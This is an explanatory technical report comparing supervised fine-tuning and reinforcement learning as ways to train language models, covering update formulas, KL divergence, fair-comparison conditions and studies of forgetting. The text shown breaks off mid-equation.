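# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as routes to the same behaviour in language models

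## The two training signals and the parts of a model they change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways of changing the behaviour of a language model that has already learned to produce text. In SFT, developers collect example responses and train the model to make them more probable. In RL, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more probable. Both methods can teach a model the same behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or working through arithmetic step by step. But two models that give identical test answers may still work differently inside, which matters when test results are used to predict what a model will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

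### From predicting text to shaping answers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, its billions of tunable numbers, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text.

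A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into SFT, training on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Developers mix these methods freely, so a released model is rarely the product of only one. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, uses SFT, then RL, then SFT on filtered output from the RL stage, then RL again.

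For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response under the model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the pretraining loss on different data. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce responses rather than user questions. Every token in the response has equal weight, so a comma counts as much as the token that carries the answer.

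The RL objective is an expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In reinforcement learning, the model itself generates $y$. The reward $r$ may come from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, or from a reward model, a network that developers have fitted to human preferences. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term broadly for methods that choose sequences of actions to maximise expected reward. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, reserve it for the online case, where the model generates new responses throughout training. This report uses the narrower definition.

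To climb this objective, a policy-gradient algorithm raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage $A$, which measures how much better the response did than the average for that prompt. ("Policy" is RL's word for the model as a chooser of actions.) Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several small steps on each batch of responses. For every token it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote the batch, and it maximises

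$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Once a good token's probability has risen by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$, the gradient for that token drops to zero, which limits how far one batch can move the model. PPO computes its advantages using a value model, a second network that estimates the expected reward from each point in the response.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and sets each one's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where almost every answer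 is right or almost every answer is wrong. Some variants leave out the division.

### What each signal does to a single choice

The two methods are easiest to compare on one prompt with a short list of possible answers, where answer $i$ has logit $z_i$, probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$. The simplification is milder than it looks, because RL for language models often treats a whole response as one action with one reward. Everything follows from a single derivative, that of $\log p_y$ with respect to $z_i$, which equals 1 minus $p_i$ for the answer $y$ itself and minus $p_i$ for all the others. SFT on example $y$ follows that derivative directly:

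$$\Delta z_i \propto \mathbf{1}\{i=y\} - p_i$$

RL samples answer $j$ with probability $p_j$ and multiplies the same derivative by the reward. Summing over all the answers it might have sampled gives the exact policy gradient:

$$\Delta z_i \propto \sum_j p_j R_j\,(\mathbf{1}\{i=j\} - p_i) = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R), \qquad \bar R = \sum_j p_j R_j$$

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the general version, with the advantage in place of $R_i - \bar R$.

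Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a wrong answer A, 0.3 to a correct answer B and 0.1 to another correct answer C. The mean reward is 0.4. If the example in the SFT data is C, the SFT updates to the logits of A, B and C are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. The RL updates are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. SFT lowers B, although it is correct, because it is not the example. RL raises both correct answers, and raises B three times as much as C because B already had three times the probability. Each set of updates sums to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that training of this kind redistributes probability and never shifts all the logits together.

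Because the RL formula includes the factor $p_i$, an excellent answer that the model almost never produces gets almost no update, however high its reward. In SFT, by contrast, the push on the example is $1 - p_y$, which grows as the example's probability falls. Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the example response and zero on everything else, so an example with probability 0.001 has an implied reward of 1,000.

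In practice, training uses samples rather than the exact sum. In the version that *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) analyses, the sampled answer's logit moves by $(1-p_i)(R-b)$ and every other logit by $-p_i(R-b)$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. A successful sample therefore acts exactly like an SFT example with a weight of $R-b$. When a sample fails, $R$ is below $b$, so its own logit falls and the others rise. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that under GRPO the others rise in proportion to the probability each already has, so the gains go mostly to the most likely alternatives. SFT has no equivalent of a failed sample. In the analysis of *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), tokens other than the example get a reward of exactly zero, and their probabilities fall only because all probabilities must sum to one.

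(Some published formulas carry one more factor of the sampled token's probability. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) is a case in point: its loss uses the probability itself where the formulas above use the logarithm.)

### Whose text, and how far from the start

On-policy data are responses written by the model being trained. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a human expert, a stronger model or a much older version of the same model. According to Lambert, policy-gradient runs commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, so the data become slightly off-policy. The ratio $\rho$ in PPO and GRPO corrects for that difference.

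A second distance runs between the trained model and its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats when the logarithm is natural:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. If $P$ splits two answers 90 to 10 and $Q$ splits them evenly, the divergence is 0.37 nats from $P$ to $Q$ and 0.51 nats from $Q$ to $P$. Many RL runs include a KL penalty by maximising expected reward minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before RL. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

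Both training signals can be written as KL divergences, but in opposite directions. Averaged over the data, the SFT loss equals the divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, plus a constant. Maximising the penalised RL objective is the same as minimising the divergence from the model to a target distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the reference model tilted towards high reward. This second identity holds only when the penalty weight $\beta$ is above zero, and Lambert notes that many RL recipes for reasoning now switch the penalty off. Arguments based on the symmetry don't apply to those recipes.

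### How close SFT can come to RL

Nothing obliges SFT to use somebody else's text. In rejection sampling, developers draw many responses from the model (10 to 30 or more per prompt, in the successful cases Lambert describes), score them, keep the good ones and run ordinary SFT on those. The formulas above show how near this comes to RL. With rewards of 0 and 1, and with every success kept, answer $i$ makes up a share $q_i = p_i R_i / \bar R$ of the filtered data. The average SFT update on that data is

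$$q_i - p_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \bar R)}{\bar R}$$

which is the exact policy gradient divided by the model's success rate. In the example with answers A, B and C, the filtered data hold B and C in a ratio of three to one, and the updates are −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15, or 2.5 times the RL updates. SFT on the single example C lowered B, and the same loss on the model's own successes raises it. The sign of that update depends on who wrote the data.

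The SFT and RL updates match exactly only for the first step. SFT trains on a fixed file of responses, and its update shrinks to zero once the model matches the file's proportions by producing B three times as often as C. RL draws new samples from the changed model, and it keeps raising the probability of B faster than that of C as long as some answers are still wrong. Developers can narrow this difference by periodically filtering a new set of samples for SFT.

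Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the policy gradient averaged over all possible answers, so with 0/1 rewards the successes alone give the correct average gradient. In a batch of eight answers, however, failures matter because, with a baseline, the update directly lowers the probability of sampled wrong answers, which filtered SFT would discard. Jiang and colleagues also cite work by Qin and Springenberg, who interpret SFT on curated data as maximising a lower bound on an RL objective with sparse rewards.

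"SFT versus RL" therefore combines at least three choices: who writes the responses, whether the model is trained against failed responses, and how long the data stay fixed. An experiment that compares SFT on a stronger model's solutions with GRPO changes all three at once, so any of them could explain a difference between the two resulting models.

Preference optimisation makes yet another combination of these choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs, each with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt. Its loss is

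$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. DPO's inventors derived the loss from the KL-penalised RL objective, but training involves no sampling and no separate reward model. Only the margin between the two responses counts, and Lambert observes that the probabilities of both often fall, the rejected one further, which may shift probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) stays closer to SFT. It combines an SFT-like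 pull towards the chosen response with a small penalty that favours it over the rejected one, and it needs no reference model.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Do failures push back? | How long the data stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | No | The whole run |
| SFT on own filtered samples | The model, before the run | No | Until the next round of sampling |
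| ORPO | Often other models | Yes, through a small penalty | The whole run |
| DPO | Often other models | Yes, in every pair | The whole run |
| PPO, GRPO | The model, throughout the run | Yes, when they score below the baseline | A few gradient steps |

Comparing SFT with DPO can show the effect of training against bad responses, but not the effect of a model learning from responses it generates during training, which distinguishes online RL.

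### The parts inside

All of these methods update the weights through backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer to convert the gradient at the logits into a change in every trainable weight. SFT and RL differ in the text they train on and in the number that multiplies each token's gradient, so any internal difference between the finished models must originate in one or both of these.

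Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process every token position in parallel. Each position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. An activation is any number the model computes while processing a particular text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

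Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers mostly work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one recognisable property, such as the text being in French. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and watching how the output changes. A probe can detect information that plays no part in what the model writes, whereas steering tests whether a direction affects the output. To find which heads and MLPs produce a given behaviour, researchers use other tools, such as patching, which swaps activations between two runs.

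LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with less memory by freezing the original weights and training pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. It works with SFT, preference optimisation and RL. Because LoRA restricts the weight change to a few directions, the weight changes in two models trained with it may look similar for that reason alone. Comparing a LoRA run with a full fine-tuning run also mixes the effect of this restriction with the effect of the training signal.

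## What it means for two models to behave the same

It only makes sense to ask whether an SFT model and an RL model work alike internally if they behave alike, and behaviour can match more or less closely. Two models may earn the same score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), give the same answer to each problem, or assign the same probability to every possible response, either on the prompts they trained on or on any prompt at all. Two models are behaviour-matched if they agree on a stated measure over a stated set of prompts. Both must be stated because a claim of sameness can't be checked without them.

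### Four grades of sameness

Equal scores are the loosest standard for saying that two models behave the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes equal performance as a popular definition of functional similarity. The usual measure is $|q(O) - q(O')|$, where $O$ and $O'$ are the two models' outputs and $q$ is a score such as accuracy. This is easy to compute, but two models with 95% accuracy can fail on entirely different problems, so that one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the benchmark. Equality also needs a tolerance, because two training runs that differ only in random seed rarely score exactly the same.

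Whether two models count as the same can depend on how they are scored. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on counting puzzles with a single integer as the answer. Some runs used SFT on the base model's own correct answers. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the SFT models scored 65.9% to 69.6%, against 67.3% for the base model. With tokens sampled at random from the models' probabilities, the SFT models scored 51.2% to 54.4%, against 42.5% for the base model. SFT had therefore changed the models in a way that barely affected greedy accuracy. The models trained with GRPO scored 70.1% to 77.1% with one sampled answer per problem, far above the base model. Yet with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference within sampling error.

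If two models agree only in their scores, an internal difference between them may simply be what makes their answers differ, and anyone could have seen that the answers differ by reading them. The two Qwen models whose weights and features are discussed later are matched in this way, with nearly equal mathematics scores.

Checking whether two models give the same answer to each item is a stricter test than comparing their overall scores, because models with equal scores can fail on different problems. But one model may give an answer with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.99, and greedy decoding will print the same answer for both. The models can also reach the same final number through different reasoning. When the answers match, researchers can ask whether both models compute them in the same way, though some of the internal differences they find may only reflect differences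 in confidence or wording.

Two models have equal output distributions on the training prompts when $\pi_1(y \mid x) = \pi_2(y \mid x)$ for every response $y$ to every training prompt $x$. The KL divergence between them on those prompts is then zero, and no test of their outputs on those prompts can tell them apart. Internal differences still matter because we can use them to predict how the models will respond to other prompts. Suppose two models refuse every dangerous request in an English training set with identical probabilities, but one detects the danger and the other detects a list of English words that happen to occur in those requests. The models will respond differently to dangerous requests in French, and examining their internals could reveal this before anyone tests them in French. Equal distributions on the training prompts therefore don't guarantee equal scores on a new benchmark.

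If two models behave the same on every prompt, they can differ only internally, in ways that do not currently affect their behaviour. Some of these differences are trivial. Swapping two hidden units in an MLP, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Others could be real differences in method, as when two sorting programs return the same list by different steps. These might matter later if developers train the models further or compress them, or if researchers steer their activations. In practice, nobody can confirm that two separately trained models agree on every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens and any test covers only a sample.

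### Two models with 95% accuracy

A small example shows how much two models with the same score can differ. On one prompt, a base model gives probability 0.30 to a right answer A, 0.10 to another right answer B and 0.60 to a wrong answer C. A and B might be "1/2" and "0.5". The probabilities are those of the earlier example, relabelled so that C is the wrong answer. The SFT data contain only B, while the RL reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for C.

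| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, probabilities | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First SFT step, change in logits | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.60 | |
| First RL step, change in logits | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 | |
| Idealised SFT model, probabilities | 0.025 | 0.925 | 0.05 | 1.87 nats |
| Idealised RL model, probabilities | 0.7125 | 0.2375 | 0.05 | 0.70 nats |

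As in the earlier example, the first SFT step lowers the probability of the right answer that is missing from the data, and the first RL step raises it.

The last two rows are idealised end points. Each is the distribution closest to the base model that meets a target, where closeness means a small KL divergence from the trained model to the base model. The RL target is 95% accuracy, with any split between A and B. The closest such distribution multiplies both right answers by the same factor, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The SFT target is a probability of 0.925 on B. The closest distribution then divides the remaining 0.075 between A and C in their original ratio of one to two, which also gives 95% accuracy. The divergences are

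$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60} \approx 0.70$$

for the RL model and

$$0.925\ln\frac{0.925}{0.10} + 0.075\ln\frac{0.075}{0.90} \approx 1.87$$

for the SFT model. Measured in the opposite order, from the base model to the trained one, they are 1.14 and 2.01 nats.

A benchmark that records only right and wrong can't distinguish these two models. Under greedy decoding both are always right on this prompt, but the RL model always prints A and the SFT model always prints B. Answers sampled at random, one from each model, agree only 24% of the time. The models must also differ internally, since they compute different logits, but that difference follows directly from which answers the training favoured and doesn't show that SFT and RL build different kinds of mechanism.

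In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) created the same ambiguity by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions reach 100% accuracy. SFT trained the network on labels from one of these distributions, chosen arbitrarily, whereas the RL reward depended only on parity.

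An actual RL run may not keep the ratio of A to B at three to one. The optimum under a KL penalty does keep it, because the penalised objective weights every right answer by the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$. A penalty weight $\beta$ of about 0.30 gives the RL row of the table. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that already probable sequences dominate on-policy updates, so policy gradient without a penalty widens the ratio from the first step. In this example, following the exact policy gradient in very small steps until accuracy reaches 95% gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05. The ratio of A to B is then about eleven to one, and the divergence from the base model is 0.79 nats. The same calculation for SFT ends at about 0.04, 0.91 and 0.05, with a divergence of 1.79 nats. RL still ends closer to the base model than SFT does, although the exact ratios of the idealised models no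 longer hold.

### Different reasoning beneath the score

Real responses are long, and two correct solutions can differ in much more than how they write a number. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size they compared a Qwen2.5 base model, a version trained from it with GRPO or a close variant, and a version trained by SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1. They also included a model trained with SFT and then RL. The test problems came from the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and each model produced 256 responses per problem.

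To count distinct solutions, the researchers measured how many short character sequences each pair of responses shared, then clustered similar responses, treating correct and incorrect ones separately. The table gives the average number of clusters per problem on AIME 2024, first for correct responses and then for incorrect ones.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 / 88.2 | 7.3 / 82.5 | 7.5 / 157.5 |
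| RL from base | 3.3 / 46.1 | 3.3 / 27.2 | 1.9 / 23.4 |
| SFT | 22.2 / 82.2 | 39.1 / 38.8 | 38.5 / 26.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 / 22.6 | 25.6 / 14.6 | 31.0 / 17.8 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that RL compresses incorrect solutions while SFT expands correct ones, and the AIME 2024 figures are consistent with this at all three model sizes. RL from the base model also reduced the number of correct clusters. Their claim that SFT preserves incorrect solutions fits only the smallest model well. At 14B, the base model has 157.5 incorrect clusters and the SFT model has 26.8. SFT also didn't expand correct solutions at 14B on AMC 2023, where the base model has 32.8 correct clusters and the SFT model has 24.1.

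In a second analysis, the researchers compared single steps. They split the responses into sentences, turned each sentence into a vector with a separate embedding model, and sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 groups. Each response then traces a path from group to group. If the groups are ranked by how often responses visit them, the frequency falls roughly exponentially with rank. The decay was about 2.5 times as steep after RL as in the base model, and about a third as steep after SFT. The RL models kept returning to a small set of steps, while the SFT models spread their reasoning over many. Two measures of how central a group is to the network of paths showed the same pattern. However, both SFT and RL added small loops to the paths, which the researchers connect with backtracking and checking.

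These results describe the text the models produce. The researchers compared responses in a shared sentence embedding because each model's own activations occupy a different space, so the results capture behaviour in finer detail than accuracy does but don't show whether the models work the same way internally. The researchers also report large performance gaps between the RL models and the models that had SFT, and a model with more correct responses has more chances for those responses to fall into separate clusters. The prompt formats differed as well, and at 1.5B and 7B the base and RL models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, while the others had 16,000.

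The larger problem is the training data, which Matsutani and colleagues say they did not control. In an extra experiment, they ran SFT on the 1.5B base model again, using another set of reasoning traces with one response per problem. On AIME 2024 this model had 6.9 correct and 188.9 incorrect clusters, against 22.2 and 82.2 for the model trained on the DeepSeek-R1 responses. Compared with the base model, the new traces more than doubled the number of incorrect clusters, while the DeepSeek-R1 responses slightly reduced it. The study is good evidence that models with similar scores can reason very differently, but it can't show that SFT or RL as such caused those differences.

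### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference to the training signal, a study has to keep six other things equal, or at least measure how far they differ:

- the base model, including its exact pretrained weights;
- the training prompts and their format;
- the author of the responses, which may be the model in training, an earlier version of it, or another source;
- the dose, meaning the amount of training;
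- the set of weights that training can change, such as all of them or only LoRA matrices;
- the starting checkpoint, because many RL runs begin from a model that has already been through SFT.

The base model sets a common starting score, but it can also affect which method forgets less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) simulated forgetting with simple bell-shaped distributions and found that SFT can forget less than RL when the starting distribution has one peak, while RL is more robust when there are several. If the starting distribution can reverse the result, comparisons across different base models are hard to interpret.

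Chaudhry's comparison comes close to meeting the conditions on the list. The SFT and GRPO runs shared a base model, prompts, an answer checker, a response limit and a LoRA setup, and neither method started from an SFT checkpoint. Chaudhry searched over 27 hyperparameter runs for SFT but used a single recipe for GRPO. After training on puzzles that the base model sometimes solved, the GRPO models scored 77.8% on a separate test set and the SFT models scored 66.9%. With the easy and mixed-difficulty training sets, where both methods had the same number of sampled responses available, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on the same test. The evidence covers one synthetic task with three seeds per condition.

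The responses still came from different models. The base model generated all of the SFT data before training, whereas GRPO used responses from the model as it changed. Chaudhry tested the effect of this difference by running SFT in three rounds, with new responses from the latest model in the second and third. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failed responses or from its more frequent sampling, since it drew new responses 300 times.

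*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) places more importance on fresh data. Its main method trains only on correct, sufficiently short responses, which it keeps resampling from the current model. The comparison method uses the same filter and number of questions but refreshes its data only once for every 50 steps of the main method. The authors attribute the gains to on-policy data rather than a more complex objective. Describing training data as "the model's own responses" is therefore too imprecise unless a study also reports how old those responses are.

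Dose is difficult to equalise because it can be measured in several units. On the mixed-difficulty prompts, Chaudhry's SFT runs averaged 1,992 optimiser steps and 15.9 million training tokens, while the GRPO runs took 300 steps and 23.0 million tokens, so SFT had the larger dose in steps but the smaller one in tokens. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) had the same problem with diffusion language models, which refine a whole response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It compared SFT on another model's responses with an RL method that mixed such responses with the model's own. When both had used equal numbers of outside responses, the RL method peaked at 89.5% accuracy and SFT at 83.2%. When the comparison matched training steps instead, SFT was ahead early on and the RL method overtook it later, so a study that matched steps and stopped early would have found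 SFT better.

The starting checkpoint can matter as much as the method. Among the 1.5B models on AIME 2024, the one trained with RL directly from the base model has 3.3 correct clusters, and the one that had SFT first has 22.5. Both are usually called "RL models", although their RL recipes also differed. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed several versions of the SFT loss with online RL on logic puzzles, and warns that an advantage after SFT may not persist after RL. An RL model that began from an SFT checkpoint may therefore reflect both methods, and only a comparison with that checkpoint can show what RL added.

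Even a study that met every condition on the list might not produce behaviour-matched models. On the easiest third of Chaudhry's test problems, all the SFT and GRPO groups scored between 92% and 97%. On the hardest third, the SFT groups scored 23.3% to 29.7% and the GRPO groups 40.7% to 58.0%. To make the overall scores equal, a researcher would have to stop the runs at different points or change their settings, and the doses would no longer match. Shenfeld and colleagues accepted unmatched doses. They trained dozens of models per method on the same prompts under different settings, then compared the methods at similar scores on the new task.

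## Why the two signals might produce different solutions

There is a well-known argument that RL should change a model less than SFT does, even when both teach it the same behaviour. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. RL trains a model on its own outputs, while SFT usually trains it on text from another source.
2. As a result, RL tends to reach a rewarded solution that is close to the base model in KL divergence.
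3. If a model's outputs have changed little, its internals have changed little too.
4. So RL should leave a smaller internal trace than SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training a model on its own outputs tends to keep the KL divergence from the original model small. They use the name RL's Razor for the principle that, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find those closest to the original model. The evidence for this is fairly good, although the effect depends on more than whether the model wrote the training text. The evidence that a small change in outputs also means a small change in internals is much weaker.

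### How filtering keeps a solution close

Suppose a base model gives total probability $p(S)$ to the set $S$ of correct answers to a prompt. Filtering its answers by rejection sampling gives the distribution $p(y \mid S) = p(y)/p(S)$. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log p(S) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

The term $-\log p(S)$ is the same for every perfect solution, and the other term is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. Filtering therefore gives the perfect solution closest to the base model.

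Shenfeld and colleagues build their theory of RL on this result. They describe policy gradient with 0/1 rewards as a loop that keeps the current model's rewarded answers and fits the model to them. Under certain conditions, the loop converges to the one perfect solution, of all those possible, that has the smallest divergence from the trained model to the base model.

The formula also shows how the reward affects the distance from the base model. If the reward accepts only one answer, there is only one perfect solution, so SFT and RL can't reach different ones. If it accepts many, SFT can end up far from the base model while RL stays near. But RL can't stay near when the base model rarely succeeds. A model that is right 40% of the time must move at least 0.92 nats to become perfect, and one that is right once in 1,000 attempts must move at least 6.9. In the simulations in *Retaining by Doing*,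 RL also began to forget old behaviour as the new task moved further from the starting distribution.

The convergence proof requires the distributions that the model can represent to form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition. The proof also requires each fit to be exact, or the errors to have a finite sum. Ordinary policy gradient takes only a small step towards the filtered distribution before drawing new samples. For a softmax over a short list of answers, the probability of a wrong answer then falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so the sum of the errors grows without limit.

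This is why RL without a KL penalty didn't keep the ratio between the two right answers in the earlier three-answer example. In the model of RL that Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, such drift without a penalty ends with all the probability on the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Even this collapsed solution is fairly close to the base model, because putting all the probability on one answer $y$ gives a KL divergence from the base model of $-\log p(y)$ nats, which is lowest for the likeliest correct answer. RL is therefore biased towards nearby solutions, but it doesn't always find the nearest one.

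### Forgetting as a test of closeness

To test the theory, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT data were correct responses from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers measured forgetting as lost performance on unrelated tasks. The RL models improved on the new task while their older skills barely changed. The SFT models forgot more as they improved, most sharply in mathematics.

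Their small digit-classifying network allowed a more precise test. They had also pretrained it to recognise clothing, so they could measure how much of that skill it lost while learning to sort digits into even and odd. Across about 500 runs per method, one curve related forgetting to the KL divergence from the base network to the trained one, measured only on the new digit task. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71%. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in the convergence theorem. In the digit network, the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.)

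In the most informative experiment, the researchers considered label distributions that always gave the correct parity and calculated, for each image, the one closest to the base network's own predictions. A network trained with SFT on labels drawn from these distributions forgot less than one trained with RL. The researchers also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and it matched its teacher on both tasks to within noise. In this setting, the amount of forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

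### Why the model's own text is not enough

For a language model, rejection sampling means sampling responses from the base model and keeping only the correct ones. This approximates the distribution closest to the base model among those that are always correct. SFT on these responses uses only the model's own text, so if forgetting depended only on where the training text came from, this kind of SFT should cause as little forgetting as RL.

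*Retaining by Doing* tested this with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, called Self-SFT, the initial model generated five responses to each prompt, and SFT trained it on all the correct ones. In another, SFT trained it on correct responses from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the results for the two smallest models after training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The drop is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

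| Base model | Method | Drop | KL from base to trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Self-SFT | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT on the larger model's responses | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Self-SFT | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT on the larger model's responses | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Here, SFT on a model's own responses caused slightly more forgetting than SFT on another model's responses, and both caused far more than GRPO. This is likely because five responses are a tiny sample of the filtered distribution, and training on them repeatedly can make them far more probable than they are in that distribution.

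When the researchers generated new data from the current model at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts), SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses collected during a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than GRPO itself. The argument for RL's closeness therefore can't rest only on RL using the model's own outputs. Data from the current model or a recent version of it seems to help, and SFT can use such data too.

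Other parts of RL matter less. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO behaved like a version that ignored failed responses, which amounts to SFT on continuously refreshed successes. SimPO, a preference-optimisation method that trains against failures but uses fixed data, behaved like ordinary SFT. *Retaining by Doing* found that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method with no advantage estimate, generally caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic puzzle, SFT lost 36.4 points on other tasks and REINFORCE lost none. But REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points on the puzzle, against 60.4 for GRPO, so the lack of forgetting may be partly due to how little the model learned. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

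Lowering the learning rate tenfold made self-SFT forget less, but it didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two. This suggests that SFT can't match RL simply by using a lower learning rate, although two learning rates are too few to be sure.

The table also suggests that KL divergence does not fully explain forgetting. For both base models, SFT on the larger model's responses produced a larger KL divergence than Self-SFT but less forgetting. Across the models, methods and tasks that *Retaining by Doing* measured, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

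### From a small change in outputs to a small change inside

Even if RL always stayed close to the base model in KL, it wouldn't follow that its internal trace was small. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

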